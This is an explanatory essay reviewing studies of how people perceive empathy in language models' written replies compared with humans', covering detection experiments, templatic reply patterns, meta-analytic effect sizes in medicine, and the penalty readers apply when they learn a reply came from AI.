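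The answers contained much more information about their source than human judges used. A simple statistical model that compared twelve features of the paired answers, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, identified the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% of the time for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also a better judge than people, with a *d*′ of about 2 on both tasks. People kept treating a long answer as a sign of a machine, which had worked for GPT-4. But GPT-5's answers were no longer distinctively long, and denser punctuation and fewer typing errors had become better clues.

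These results show that the machine's answers differed from the human ones in some way, but not that the machine understood the characters less well. A difference counts against a model's empathy only if it is the kind that a lack of empathy would produce. Punctuation is about as weak a sign of empathy as handwriting, which can distinguish two doctors who are equally kind to their patients.

### Recurring templates

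Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared how language models and people build supportive replies. They began with ten "tactics", including paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings, giving advice, offering help and sharing a similar experience of one's own. In their first study, three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) and people with a background in psychology answered the same 101 Reddit posts. Human coders marked the tactics in each reply phrase by phrase, so that each reply could be represented as a sequence of tactics, written as a string of letters.

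The researchers then searched these strings, partly by hand and partly with a program, for patterns that matched as many of the models' replies as possible and covered as much of each reply as possible. The shortest pattern they settled on was

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

A question mark means the item is optional, and a plus sign means one or more of the letters in the brackets, in any order. X stands for an expression of emotion, P for paraphrase, V for validation, E for encouragement, A for advice and I for information. A reply to the woman whose father died before she could talk to him might say "I'm so sorry" (X), "You had finally found the courage to tell him" (P) and "Of course you feel robbed of that" (V), then suggest that she write him a letter (A). This reply, XPVA, fits the pattern. Longer versions add more rounds of reassurance and advice.

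In a second study, the researchers looked for the same patterns in responses from three newer models and in top-rated comments by Reddit users. This time, a language model did the coding. The results for the full set of patterns were as follows.

| Writers | Replies that match | Share of a matching reply that the pattern covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | 83–90% | 85–92% |
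| People with a background in psychology | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 | 60–83% | 81–91% |
| Reddit users | 6% | 90% |

The second study is the fairer test because the researchers had fitted the patterns to the replies in the first. But part of the contrast in the second study comes from the choice of human writers. About 68% of the Reddit comments disclosed something about the writer's own life, compared with 17% of the replies by people with a background in psychology and none by the models in the first study. People trained to paraphrase and validate will naturally write more like a model than strangers who want to talk about their own experiences.

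If half the replies came from models, a judge who attributed a reply to a model whenever it fit the template, and to a person otherwise, would be right about 73% of the time in the first study and 82% in the second. Readers of the therapists' replies did worse, although they judged different texts. The judge would do better with several replies from the same writer. At the first study's rates, three replies in a row would all fit the template about 64% of the time for a model and 7% of the time for a person, if each reply were independent of the last. That independence is doubtful for people, since a counsellor may follow her own routine every time. The template would therefore be more useful for telling a model from a friend than from a professional.

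Gueorguieva and colleagues expect readers to notice the pattern after repeated use, but they didn't test this. Two other studies offer some indirect support. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at detecting the machine. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, frequent chatbot users were better at finding GPT-5's answer, though not the human's. These correlations don't show that people had learned this particular template. Still, someone who confides in a chatbot every night will soon have read far more of its replies than any judge read in these experiments. But the chatbot may vary its approach as it learns what that person likes, which the template study did not examine.

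### Friends, voices and what happens afterwards

In most of these experiments, the judges didn't know the writers. A longtime friend has much more evidence to judge by. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could imitate a particular person. They gave a system built on a language model ten years of one researcher's private messages. Twenty of the researcher's friends and colleagues then chatted for up to ten minutes with both the researcher and the imitation about a problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and said which was which.

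They chose the real person in thirteen of the twenty rounds, which does not differ significantly from chance (*p* = 0.26). As Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge, the study was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. Even if friends could pick the right person 65% of the time, an experiment with twenty rounds would fail to detect that ability about three times in four. The rules also discouraged questions such as what one friend had given the other for a birthday, because these would have made the game trivial. So the study tested whether friends could recognise each other's way of writing, and largely left out the shared past that a friend draws on when offering comfort. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a separate test in which imitations of a person did far better with strangers than with acquaintances.

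At least in 2025, people could tell machines from humans more easily in speech than in writing. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the conversations lasted between twenty seconds and a minute. The 397 judges took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The systems kept track of the conversation almost as well as people did, but failed mainly on rhythm, stress, hesitation and emotional expression, which are much of what we listen for when someone is trying to comfort us. Newer systems may well have improved on this, but text-only tests can't measure it. None of these experiments let the judges see a face.

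People also judged only the message or the conversation, not what the writer did afterwards. The couples in the therapists' contest were invented, so nobody could report a month later whether the writer had remembered them. A friend's reply often commits the friend to something, even if only to answering the phone, and we think differently of kind words when the writer doesn't follow through. Models seldom made such commitments. In the first template study, none of GPT-4 Turbo's 101 replies offered its own help, such as being there to talk.

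## Do people prefer a language model's empathic words, and by how much?

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions with doctors' answers, and many later comparisons between models and people have used the same design. They took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions for free, and paired each physician's answer with one from ChatGPT 3.5. Licensed clinicians then rated the "empathy or bedside manner" of each answer from one to five, without knowing who had written it. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers four or five, but only 4.6% of the physicians', according to a later review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer overall in 78.6% of their evaluations.

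The physicians' score is so low that the way they wrote on the forum probably explains much of the gap. They were volunteers answering strangers, and many may have wanted only to say whether a symptom was dangerous. ChatGPT's answers were also significantly longer. The judges were other clinicians, so the experiment doesn't show what the patients would have thought.

### Against people chosen for their compassion

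A fairer comparison would use people who were trying to be kind. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four such experiments with 556 participants in total. They began with ten short accounts of personal experiences, five happy and five painful. Ten people recruited online wrote a compassionate reply to each account. Seven graduate students and research assistants ranked the writers, and the researchers kept the replies of the top five. GPT-4 (the January 2024 version) also wrote five replies to each account, and the researchers used all of them.

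Each participant read one human reply and one GPT-4 reply to every account. They rated how well each reply reflected the person's emotional state, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was (which counted against it). They then chose the better of the two. In the first experiment, the 54 participants did not know who had written the replies. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 out of 5 for compassion, and the selected writers' replies averaged 3.50. The second experiment, with 197 participants, had a similar result.

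For the third experiment, the researchers recruited five volunteers who answer crisis calls at the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto. GPT-4's replies again averaged 4.08 for compassion, and the volunteers' averaged 3.47. Participants who didn't know the sources chose GPT-4's reply 74% of the time, compared with 62% for those who did. In the fourth experiment, all 58 participants knew the sources, and they also rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than the crisis volunteers'.

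When Ovsyannikova and colleagues directly compared replies from the crisis volunteers and from people recruited online, raters found them about equally compassionate and preferred neither. This is less surprising given the volunteers' task. They had trained to talk to callers on the telephone, where they can ask a question, wait through a silence and change course if they have misjudged something, but here they typed a single message to somebody who did not exist. There were also only five of them, and adding more raters would not show how other volunteers would do.

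GPT-4's lead was larger when the news was bad. In the first experiment, it led by 0.85 of a point on the painful accounts and 0.32 on the happy ones. The difference was smaller against the crisis volunteers (0.71 and 0.51), but GPT-4 led by more on the painful accounts in all four experiments. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that people with good news care more about hearing from someone close to them. They also suggest that compassion is aimed at relieving distress, so it shows more clearly in replies to painful accounts. I think the second explanation is more likely to matter in a study of strangers' replies, since "compassionate" is an odd word for a good message of congratulation.

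Howick and colleagues doubted that bots would outperform "very empathic human clinicians", and these experiments come closer to that comparison than Ayers and colleagues' work does. But none of the writers was a clinician answering a patient, and none of the raters had received the replies as comfort for their own troubles.

### Measuring the advantage

Experiments use different scales, so researchers who want to combine them convert each result into a standardised difference. This is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average:

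*d* = (average for the model − average for people) / standard deviation.

For example, in the first of Festor and colleagues' experiments on relationship advice, readers gave GPT-4's texts an average of 4.08 out of 5 for detecting the friend's emotional state, and gave the human texts 3.56. Dividing the difference of 0.52 by the standard deviation of about 1.04 gives a *d* of 0.50.

To see what such a number means, imagine drawing one model reply and one human reply at random and comparing their ratings. If both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the difference between the two draws is also normal. Its average is *d* standard deviations, and its own spread is √2 times as large as that of the original ratings. The probability that the model's reply scores higher is therefore

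Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. When *d* is zero, this gives 50%. Real ratings on a five-point scale include many ties and bunch up near the top, so the conversion is approximate.

The larger of two recent estimates comes from *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), which found fifteen studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots with health professionals on material from real patients. In thirteen of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. The researchers could combine results from a slightly different set of thirteen studies, and the average difference was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. By the formula above, a random ChatGPT reply would outscore a random professional's reply about 73% of the time.

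Howcroft and colleagues also describe the difference as roughly two points on a ten-point scale. That holds only if the standard deviation is about 2.3 points. If it were 1.5 points, the same result would be a difference of 1.3 points.

The other estimate covers a wider range of settings. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews how people perceive empathy from models and from humans, supported by a separate short paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*. Gueorguieva and colleagues report an average difference of 0.54 across nineteen effects, all favouring the model. With a difference of that size, a random model reply would outscore a random human one about 65% of the time. The agreement across all nineteen effects is strong evidence about the direction of the difference, unless experiments with the opposite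 result tend to go unpublished.

The two estimates are compatible, since 0.54 is the lower end of Howcroft and colleagues' interval. The medical estimate may be higher because many of the professionals were writing as part of their job and their first concern was to give correct information, whereas participants in psychology experiments are often asked only to be supportive.

Some published effect sizes can't go into the formula. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report a difference of 0.73 for their first experiment. They calculated it by dividing the average gap by the standard deviation of that gap across participants. Their figure implies that about 77% of participants gave GPT-4 the higher average rating over the ten accounts, but it doesn't measure how often one reply beats another.

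### What the averages hide

The medical studies differ far more than chance would explain. The table below converts eight of the thirteen results that Howcroft and colleagues combined.

| Human writers | What they answered | Model | Difference | Chance that the model's reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient relations officers | Complaints | GPT-4 | 2.08 | 93% |
| Physicians (Ayers and colleagues) | Questions on Reddit | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
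| Mental health professionals | Questions on social media | GPT-4 | 0.97 | 75% |
| Reception nurses | Outpatients' questions | GPT-3.5, supervised | 0.79 | 71% |
| Doctors, nurses and other staff | Messages from their own patients | GPT-4 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Rheumatologists | Questions about lupus | GPT-4 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Neurologists | Emails about multiple sclerosis | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Dermatologists | Questions from their own patients | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 | 24% |

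The results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic. The nine GPT-4 studies had an average difference of 1.03, but the usual formula for predicting a new study's result gives a plausible range from no difference to about 2.1.

Physicians judged the dermatologists in the last row clearly more empathic than ChatGPT 3.5. Readers without medical training also favoured the dermatologists, but not significantly. The only other study in which people did better was also in dermatology. Its researchers counted phrases of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in conversations with clinicians and with Med-PaLM 2, a Google model built to answer medical questions. The clinicians used more of these phrases in total, although the model used more phrases of compassion. Nobody had told the model to be empathic, but nobody had told the chatbots that won in other studies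 to be empathic either.

These exceptions may have little to do with dermatology. Only two of the fifteen studies had professionals answer their own patients, with access to the patients' records. One is the study that the dermatologists won, and in the other GPT-4 led by 0.48, well below the average. Perhaps remembering a patient's last visit helps a doctor write something that a model couldn't write from a single message. Two studies are too few to establish this, and they differ in other ways, including the model.

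How researchers measured empathy may also have affected the results. Fourteen of the fifteen studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question. Only the multiple sclerosis study used CARE, the questionnaire central to the empathy imitation game. (Howick helped design that game and co-wrote the review.) In that study, ChatGPT 3.5 led the neurologists by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, the smallest lead in the table. The study used only four patient emails, too few to attribute the small lead to the questionnaire, but the large differences all come from cruder measures.

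Length is another possible explanation, because long replies may look as if the writer took more trouble. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, readers rated ChatGPT's full answers as significantly more empathic than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but they did not rate its brief answers significantly higher.

Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study suggests that length doesn't fully explain the models' higher empathy ratings. The human replies, by writers with a background in psychology, averaged 234 words, compared with 147 for Llama 3.1 and 166 for Qwen2.5. Raters still gave the two models 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for the people. GPT-4 Turbo, whose replies were as long as the human ones on average, scored 4.18. The standardised differences for the three models were between 0.37 and 0.45, so a random reply from each model would be rated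 above a random human reply about 60% to 62% of the time. The human writers had no patients waiting, and the models' leads over them were smaller than most of those in medicine.

### Which parts of empathy readers perceive

Most of these studies use a single rating of empathy or compassion, which could hide differences between the components of empathy. Festor and colleagues asked about each component separately. In their first experiment, 641 people rated relationship advice written by humans and by the same January 2024 version of GPT-4 that Ovsyannikova and colleagues used. Among readers who were told nothing about who wrote the texts, GPT-4's texts averaged 4.11 for cognitive empathy and the human texts 3.58. For motivational empathy, which corresponds to empathic concern, the averages were 4.27 for GPT-4 and 3.95 for humans.

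The humans scored higher than GPT-4 on affective empathy, 3.47 to 3.30, but the difference between the sources was not significant across the whole experiment. In a second experiment, with 500 people, GPT-4's lead in cognitive empathy grew to 0.68 standard deviations, and affective empathy again did not differ significantly. The article gives a lead of 0.68 for motivational empathy too, but the averages and spreads it reports imply about 0.38.

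Before the first experiment, Festor and colleagues had instead predicted no difference in cognitive empathy and a human advantage in affective empathy. They now suggest that affective empathy may be harder to convey through language alone. That is possible, but a writer can also score well on their question by mentioning a similar experience, which the models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study never did. So it is surprising that GPT-4 scored so close to the human writers, although its texts were chosen because they had seemed especially human.

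The scores also depended heavily on who was reading. In the first experiment, differences between raters accounted for 27% to 32% of the variation in scores, while differences between texts accounted for 19% to 22%. Some people tended to give higher scores than others, whichever text they read. People with a more positive attitude to AI gave higher ratings on every component.

In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants rated how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. GPT-4 led the crisis volunteers by 0.24 of a point for understanding, 0.30 for validation and 0.55 for caring. In Festor and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, its lead was larger for understanding than for concern. The questions may explain the difference, because the "caring" items in the fourth experiment covered visible acts such as offering support and expressing emotion, while Festor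 and colleagues asked about the author's apparent motivation. It is too early to conclude that readers find models better at understanding than at caring.

### Patients as judges

None of the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' fifteen studies had asked the questions whose answers they judged. Some studies used patients as stand-ins for the people who had asked, and these patients didn't always agree with the doctors. In the lupus study, patients who judged the English answers rated GPT-4's 1.32 points higher than the rheumatologists' on a scale from 0 to 10, while doctors who judged them saw no significant difference. For the Chinese answers, the doctors rated GPT-4's significantly higher, by about half a point, and the patients didn't.

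Health professionals rated answers to questions about cancer from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude as more empathic than answers from oncologists. But in *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, breast and prostate cancer survivors who assessed health advice from chatbots named a lack of empathy as one of their main concerns. Some preferred to ask a professional for this reason, and the chatbot seemed cold especially for patients who had struggled with their mental health during the illness. Others said they didn't want empathy from a chatbot at all.

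This doesn't refute the professionals' ratings, because the survivors knew they were dealing with chatbots and described their experience instead of scoring unlabelled pairs of answers. Still, someone who has had cancer may notice omissions that a professional reading a stranger's question would miss, and comparing unlabelled answers doesn't show whether the reader wanted sympathy.

The advantage can also disappear when the subject is serious. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, thirty health professionals rated written explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. They gave at least four points for empathy to about 43% of the explanations written by physicians, 42% of those written by AI, and 85% of those drafted by AI and revised by physicians. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models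 simply write more empathically than doctors, though the study took place at a single centre and used invented scenarios.

### Conversations and newer models

Most of these comparisons end after one reply, but people who confide in a chatbot can keep talking to it. Two of the medical studies came closer to this. In one, a randomised trial at an outpatient reception in China, patients spoke either to nurses working with a system based on GPT-3.5 or to nurses alone. Software turned the patients' speech into text and the system's replies into audio. Raters judged the system more empathic, by 0.79 standard deviations, but they read only transcripts, so they couldn't hear a nurse's tone or see her body language. A human expert could also block the system's unsafe replies, so the score doesn't measure the model alone.

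In the other study, the one with Med-PaLM 2, the researchers collected real-time chats, and the clinicians used more empathic language in total than the model did. Together, the two studies show that a model can keep its advantage over more than one exchange but doesn't always do so.

The medical studies tested models that are now old, almost all of them versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the review covered none released after 2024. These studies don't establish that newer models do better. GPT-4's average lead over professionals was 1.03 and GPT-3.5's was 0.51, but the difference was not significant, and the two models were compared with different people in different specialties. GPT-4o's lead of nearly a point in the first study by Wenger and colleagues is consistent with a lasting advantage, but it can't show a trend, because that study used a different scale and compared the model with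 different people.

### Is the contest rigged?

In a February 2025 opinion piece for *The Guardian*, the psychologist MJ Crockett objected to the whole design of these experiments, calling the games in which AI "beats" people at empathy and creativity rigged. Crockett argued that people in distress turn to people they know, rather than look for "generic written responses from a stranger", and that they find common ground in faces, voices and postures. An experiment that compares only strangers' written words leaves out most of what people do well.

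The Association for Psychological Science credits Crockett, among others, with distinguishing "thin" from "thick" empathy. Thin empathy is roughly the right words, while thick empathy also involves someone who gives up time and attention, takes an emotional risk, and has a relationship with you that continues after the conversation. If that is right, contests between unnamed writers measure only thin empathy, and a model could win all of them without getting any closer to thick empathy.

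Inzlicht and Cameron, who have both worked on experiments of the kind Crockett criticises, reply in *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts* that people look for support in this form all the time. They point out that thousands of people have chosen to ask strangers questions on r/AskDocs, the forum Ayers and colleagues used. Others text their friends, see a therapist by video or write to a crisis line. If real empathy could come only from people deeply embedded in our lives, many doctors, therapists and crisis counsellors could not give it.

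They also accuse Crockett of comparing actual machines with idealised people. Friends and therapists are sometimes tired or distracted, and people often avoid empathising, even with those they love, because it is hard work. The physicians on Reddit may have sounded unkind because they were overworked. Someone who is housebound or lives far from help may not have a friend there to talk to instead of a chatbot.

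This is a good answer to the charge that the experiments study something unreal, but a less convincing defence of the claim that models are better than people at empathy. Inzlicht and Cameron compare the experiments to the Stroop task, in which you see the word GREEN printed in red and have to name the colour of the letters. Although nobody does this in daily life, it has taught psychologists a great deal about attention. But psychologists use the task to isolate a mental process, so if a computer named the colours faster than any human, they would not conclude that it was better at paying attention in everyday life.

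Inzlicht and Cameron also argue that the advantage is "far from 'rigged'", because studies outside the laboratory are finding benefits for loneliness and suicide prevention. But a chatbot can help a lonely person without helping more than a friend would, so these benefits don't show that the comparison was fair. They also compare chatbots to the telephone, which alarmed people when it was new, but as a reader commented beneath their essay, a telephone carries another person's words, whereas a chatbot often replaces that person.

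Crockett's objection therefore limits the result without overturning it. When strangers exchange single written messages, readers usually rate the model's words higher than a person's, and a great many people now exchange such messages. Comparing the model with a friend would require an experiment in which friends respond to each other's real troubles as they normally would, including by visiting, and the recipients judge the help some weeks later.

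Across Wenger and colleagues' four studies, people tended to choose empathy from a human, even though they rated the model's written empathy higher.

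## Why do the same words seem less empathic when people think a machine wrote them?

People probably treat consoling words partly as a sign of what the writer feels and will do later, and they expect little of either from a machine. Distrust of machines seems to play a part too. Psychologists call the resulting drop in ratings the AI penalty. It appears in most experiments that test for it, although its size varies and in a few it is hard to detect.

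To separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label, researchers have to mislead some of their participants. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person then received a reply from a human or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, and the label on it was sometimes false. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when the label said AI. The two effects were about equally strong, since Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that people felt equally heard by either source when both labels were true. If the effects simply add up, then

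model's lead with true labels = model's lead with identical labels − AI penalty,

and in this experiment the answer was roughly zero.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, measured the penalty more directly. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, a model wrote the replies and only the label varied. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience, then waited sixty seconds for a reply from an AI or, supposedly, another participant. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the replies. People who thought a person had written the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than those who thought an AI had. By the conversion used for the AI advantage, a reply labelled human would outscore one labelled AI about 60% of the time. Models' average advantage was 0.54 standard deviations, so a penalty of this size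 would cancel more than half of it.

The label also affected how people felt. According to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, participants who believed a human had written the words felt more comforted and understood, and less annoyed or disturbed.

The penalty persists with better models. Dora Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated the first study with 272 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, and found that replies scored 0.47 lower when labelled as AI-written. Both groups rated the replies above eight out of ten on average, so the label only slightly reduced a high score.

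### Suspecting a machine's help

Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants suspected that the "human" had used AI. The more AI help they suspected, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. This is weaker evidence than the effect of the label, because the researchers didn't assign people to be suspicious. Some readers may have suspected AI because the reply already seemed cold. Zhao found no significant effect of suspicion, though with far fewer participants.

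*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) did assign the belief, by labelling advice as coming from a human, an AI, or both together. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations. The joint label lowered them by nearly as much, 0.26, even though it said a human had taken part.

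How much readers mind the use of AI depends on the kind of writing. Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, collected 990 evaluations of six kinds of text from 261 people. When readers learned that a writer had used AI, they generally found the writer less caring, and ratings fell most sharply for social and personal messages. Readers complained of lost sincerity and too little effort.

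The label's effect also depends on the kind of empathy in a reply. For one set of studies, Rubin and colleagues had the model write replies that stressed understanding, shared feeling or care. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference to how people rated the replies that stressed understanding, but they rated the other two kinds as more empathic when they thought a human had written them. Zhao's results are similar. So people seem fairly willing to believe that a machine has understood them, and much less willing to believe that it feels for them or cares.

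### Experiments in which the label mattered less

Festor and colleagues mostly didn't find the penalty they expected in their experiments on relationship advice. In the first experiment, one group of readers was told that humans wrote all the texts, another that an AI wrote them all, and a third was told nothing about who wrote them. GPT-4 wrote half the texts in each group, so the results show how far it led when texts were correctly labelled. In the table, a positive number means that GPT-4 scored higher, on a five-point scale.

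| What readers rated | GPT-4's lead with no labels | GPT-4's lead with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Affective empathy | −0.17 | −0.23 |
| Motivational empathy | 0.32 | 0.17 |

True labels cut GPT-4's lead in quality and motivation by nearly half but didn't reverse it. None of the label's effects was statistically significant. However, the label may have been easy to overlook, as the number of people who couldn't correctly recall their instructions suggests. The researchers excluded these people, who made up 288 of the 931 participants.

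In the second experiment, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page, next to a small picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 and affective empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. The effects on cognitive and motivational empathy (*p* = 0.04 and 0.012) were not significant at the study's strict 1% threshold, but would have been at the 5% level that most psychologists use. The experiments therefore suggest that the AI label lowers ratings slightly.

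Ovsyannikova and colleagues' participants also still preferred GPT-4's replies after learning who had written them. Like Festor and colleagues' readers, they were rating replies to other people, whereas Yin and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues asked people who had just described their own troubles. This may explain part of the difference, because someone who has confided in another is likely to care whether a person was listening, while a third party can judge the reply as a piece of writing.

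### Choosing a human and rating the machine higher

Wenger and colleagues let people choose whether to receive replies from a human or an AI. For each of the twenty imagined situations in the first two studies, participants picked from one of two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and read a reply that really came from that source. The third study used sixteen situations, half of them happy, and replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected, some of them written by crisis volunteers. The fourth used situations from participants' own lives, and participants knew when they chose that they would later receive real replies to two of those situations.

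| Study | Share of choices that went to a human | Model's lead for empathy | Model's lead for feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.1% | 0.89 (a single combined score) | |
| 2 | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The leads are in points on a seven-point scale. Wenger and colleagues call this pattern the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans was consistent but modest. Depending on the study, 11% to 26% of participants chose the AI most of the time.

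The ratings may be biased, because people rated only replies from the source they had picked. Someone who picks the AI deck when she wants a tidy, reassuring paragraph will probably like what she gets. The choices are less open to this problem, because participants in the first three studies kept choosing after they had read earlier replies. They could have switched to whichever deck they rated higher, but on the whole they still favoured the human one.

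Rubin and colleagues found a similar preference when they let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait, expecting a human to understand them better, care more and leave them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some people waited just to have a human read what they had written, even though nobody would write back. Comparing replies can't measure that wish, because these people had no reply to rate.

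People can choose one thing and rate another higher without contradicting themselves. A grandmother might keep her grandson's clumsy letter and throw away one from her bank that she knows is better written. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron, one of the researchers, similarly says he might accept less empathic words from a friend he knows really well. But the people behind the "HUMAN" deck were strangers who had written their replies in advance, and participants had no relationship with them to protect.

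### Prejudice or good judgement?

People may give lower ratings to anything they think comes from a machine. When readers in Nakano and colleagues' study learned that a writer had help from AI, they judged the writer less competent and likable as well as less caring. In Reis, Reis and Kunde's experiment, the AI label lowered the advice's perceived reliability by 0.28 standard deviations, about as much as its perceived empathy. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have had a general aversion to algorithms, which other researchers have found in people seeking advice about dating or moral dilemmas.

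If the penalty is a prejudice, familiarity with AI might reduce it, but the evidence is mixed. Nakano and colleagues found that readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it, whereas Cameron says that frequent AI users in his team's studies were no more willing to choose empathy from AI.

A general prejudice against machines doesn't explain why the AI label hardly affects replies that stress understanding, and it fits even less well with experiments in which the label helped. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 people to imagine working in a university bookshop and arriving late because of traffic. Participants listened to a recording of a rude supervisor and wrote about the encounter to a "coworker" or an "AI system". They then all heard the same recorded message of support. Those who thought it came from an AI reported less anxiety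 afterwards (3.19 out of 5, compared with 3.73) and less fear that the supporter was judging them (3.00, compared with 3.45). The result was similar when the human was a stranger at a support hotline.

These two experiments date from 2021, when few people had talked to a language model, and they measured distress rather than perceived empathy. They also involved a mildly embarrassing incident, which may be why the label had the opposite effect on people's feelings from the one Rubin and colleagues found. Still, one belief could produce both results. People who think that nobody is there have less reason to feel cared for and also less reason to feel ashamed. In a pilot study in February 2025, Raveendhran and Foulk asked people what they expected of humans and AI systems. On a seven-point scale, people rated the capacity to empathise at 6.41 for humans and 2.69 for AI, and the capacity to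 judge others harshly at 6.20 for humans and 3.76 for AI.

So people appear to be relying on beliefs about what each source is like, and not just expressing dislike. An experiment on labels can show that readers take the source into account, but not whether their beliefs about it are accurate. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the people who thought a human had replied were mistaken.

### Empathy as a signal

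In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry, who worked on Rubin and colleagues' studies, proposes that the source matters because someone's empathy helps you predict how close the two of you will be and whether you can count on them later. Words that take little effort, or are automated or outsourced, are a poorer guide. Desmond Ong, who worked on the same studies, told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy strengthens a relationship, which people can draw on when they need help later.

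A small calculation shows how cheap words could lose this use even as they improve. Take the woman whose father died before she could talk to him, and suppose that one in five of her acquaintances would really help her over the following months. If 60% of these write her a thoughtful letter, and only 10% of the others go to the trouble, then the chance that someone who writes will help is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

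Now suppose that anyone can produce such a letter in ten seconds with a language model, so that 90% of the helpful acquaintances and 80% of the others send one. The chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%,

hardly better than the one in five she started with. She has more letters, and they may be better written, but she can no longer use them to tell who will come round in March.

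A letter is evidence that the writer means to help, because people who don't mean to help seldom bother to write one. Perry (2026) describes empathy as a "costly signal" in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, and reports experiments in which the effort people perceived in a human's response strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they perceived. Wenger and colleagues' results partly support this. In their second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.00 more points of perceived empathy for human replies, but only 0.59 for AI replies. Their fourth study found a difference in the same direction, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

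The same participants, however, thought that the AI had put in more effort than the humans. This is odd if people discount a machine's words because producing them takes no effort. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, in which case the ratings reflect how much effort such a reply would have taken a person.

Perry's account also fits friendships better than it fits the experiments. Most participants had no reason to expect to hear from the human writer again, so there was no future closeness to predict. The account could still hold if people learned to value empathy among family and neighbours and carry the habit over to strangers on a screen. That is plausible, but a habit that persists where it serves no purpose is hard to distinguish from a prejudice. An experimenter could test the account by telling some participants that they will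 meet the writer next week, which should increase the penalty if Perry is right.

### The argument from cost

In an earlier article (2023), Perry relied less on prediction and more on the effort empathy takes. Human empathy is demanding and limited, so a person who gives you some of it shows that you matter to them. A machine puts in neither time nor emotion, so its words don't show that "the recipient holds any unique importance". In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024), the philosophers Tagesson and Stenseke raise several objections to this argument.

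Tagesson and Stenseke argue that the value of empathy depends on more than what the recipient thinks of the empathiser. A mother's empathy for her son still has value if he doubts that it is genuine, and therapy is still useful even though some people distrust psychologists. Attitudes to machines can also change. They cite an experiment in which researchers told participants that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative motive or no motive. Those who were told that it was caring found it more empathetic, and the effect was stronger with a more sophisticated AI.

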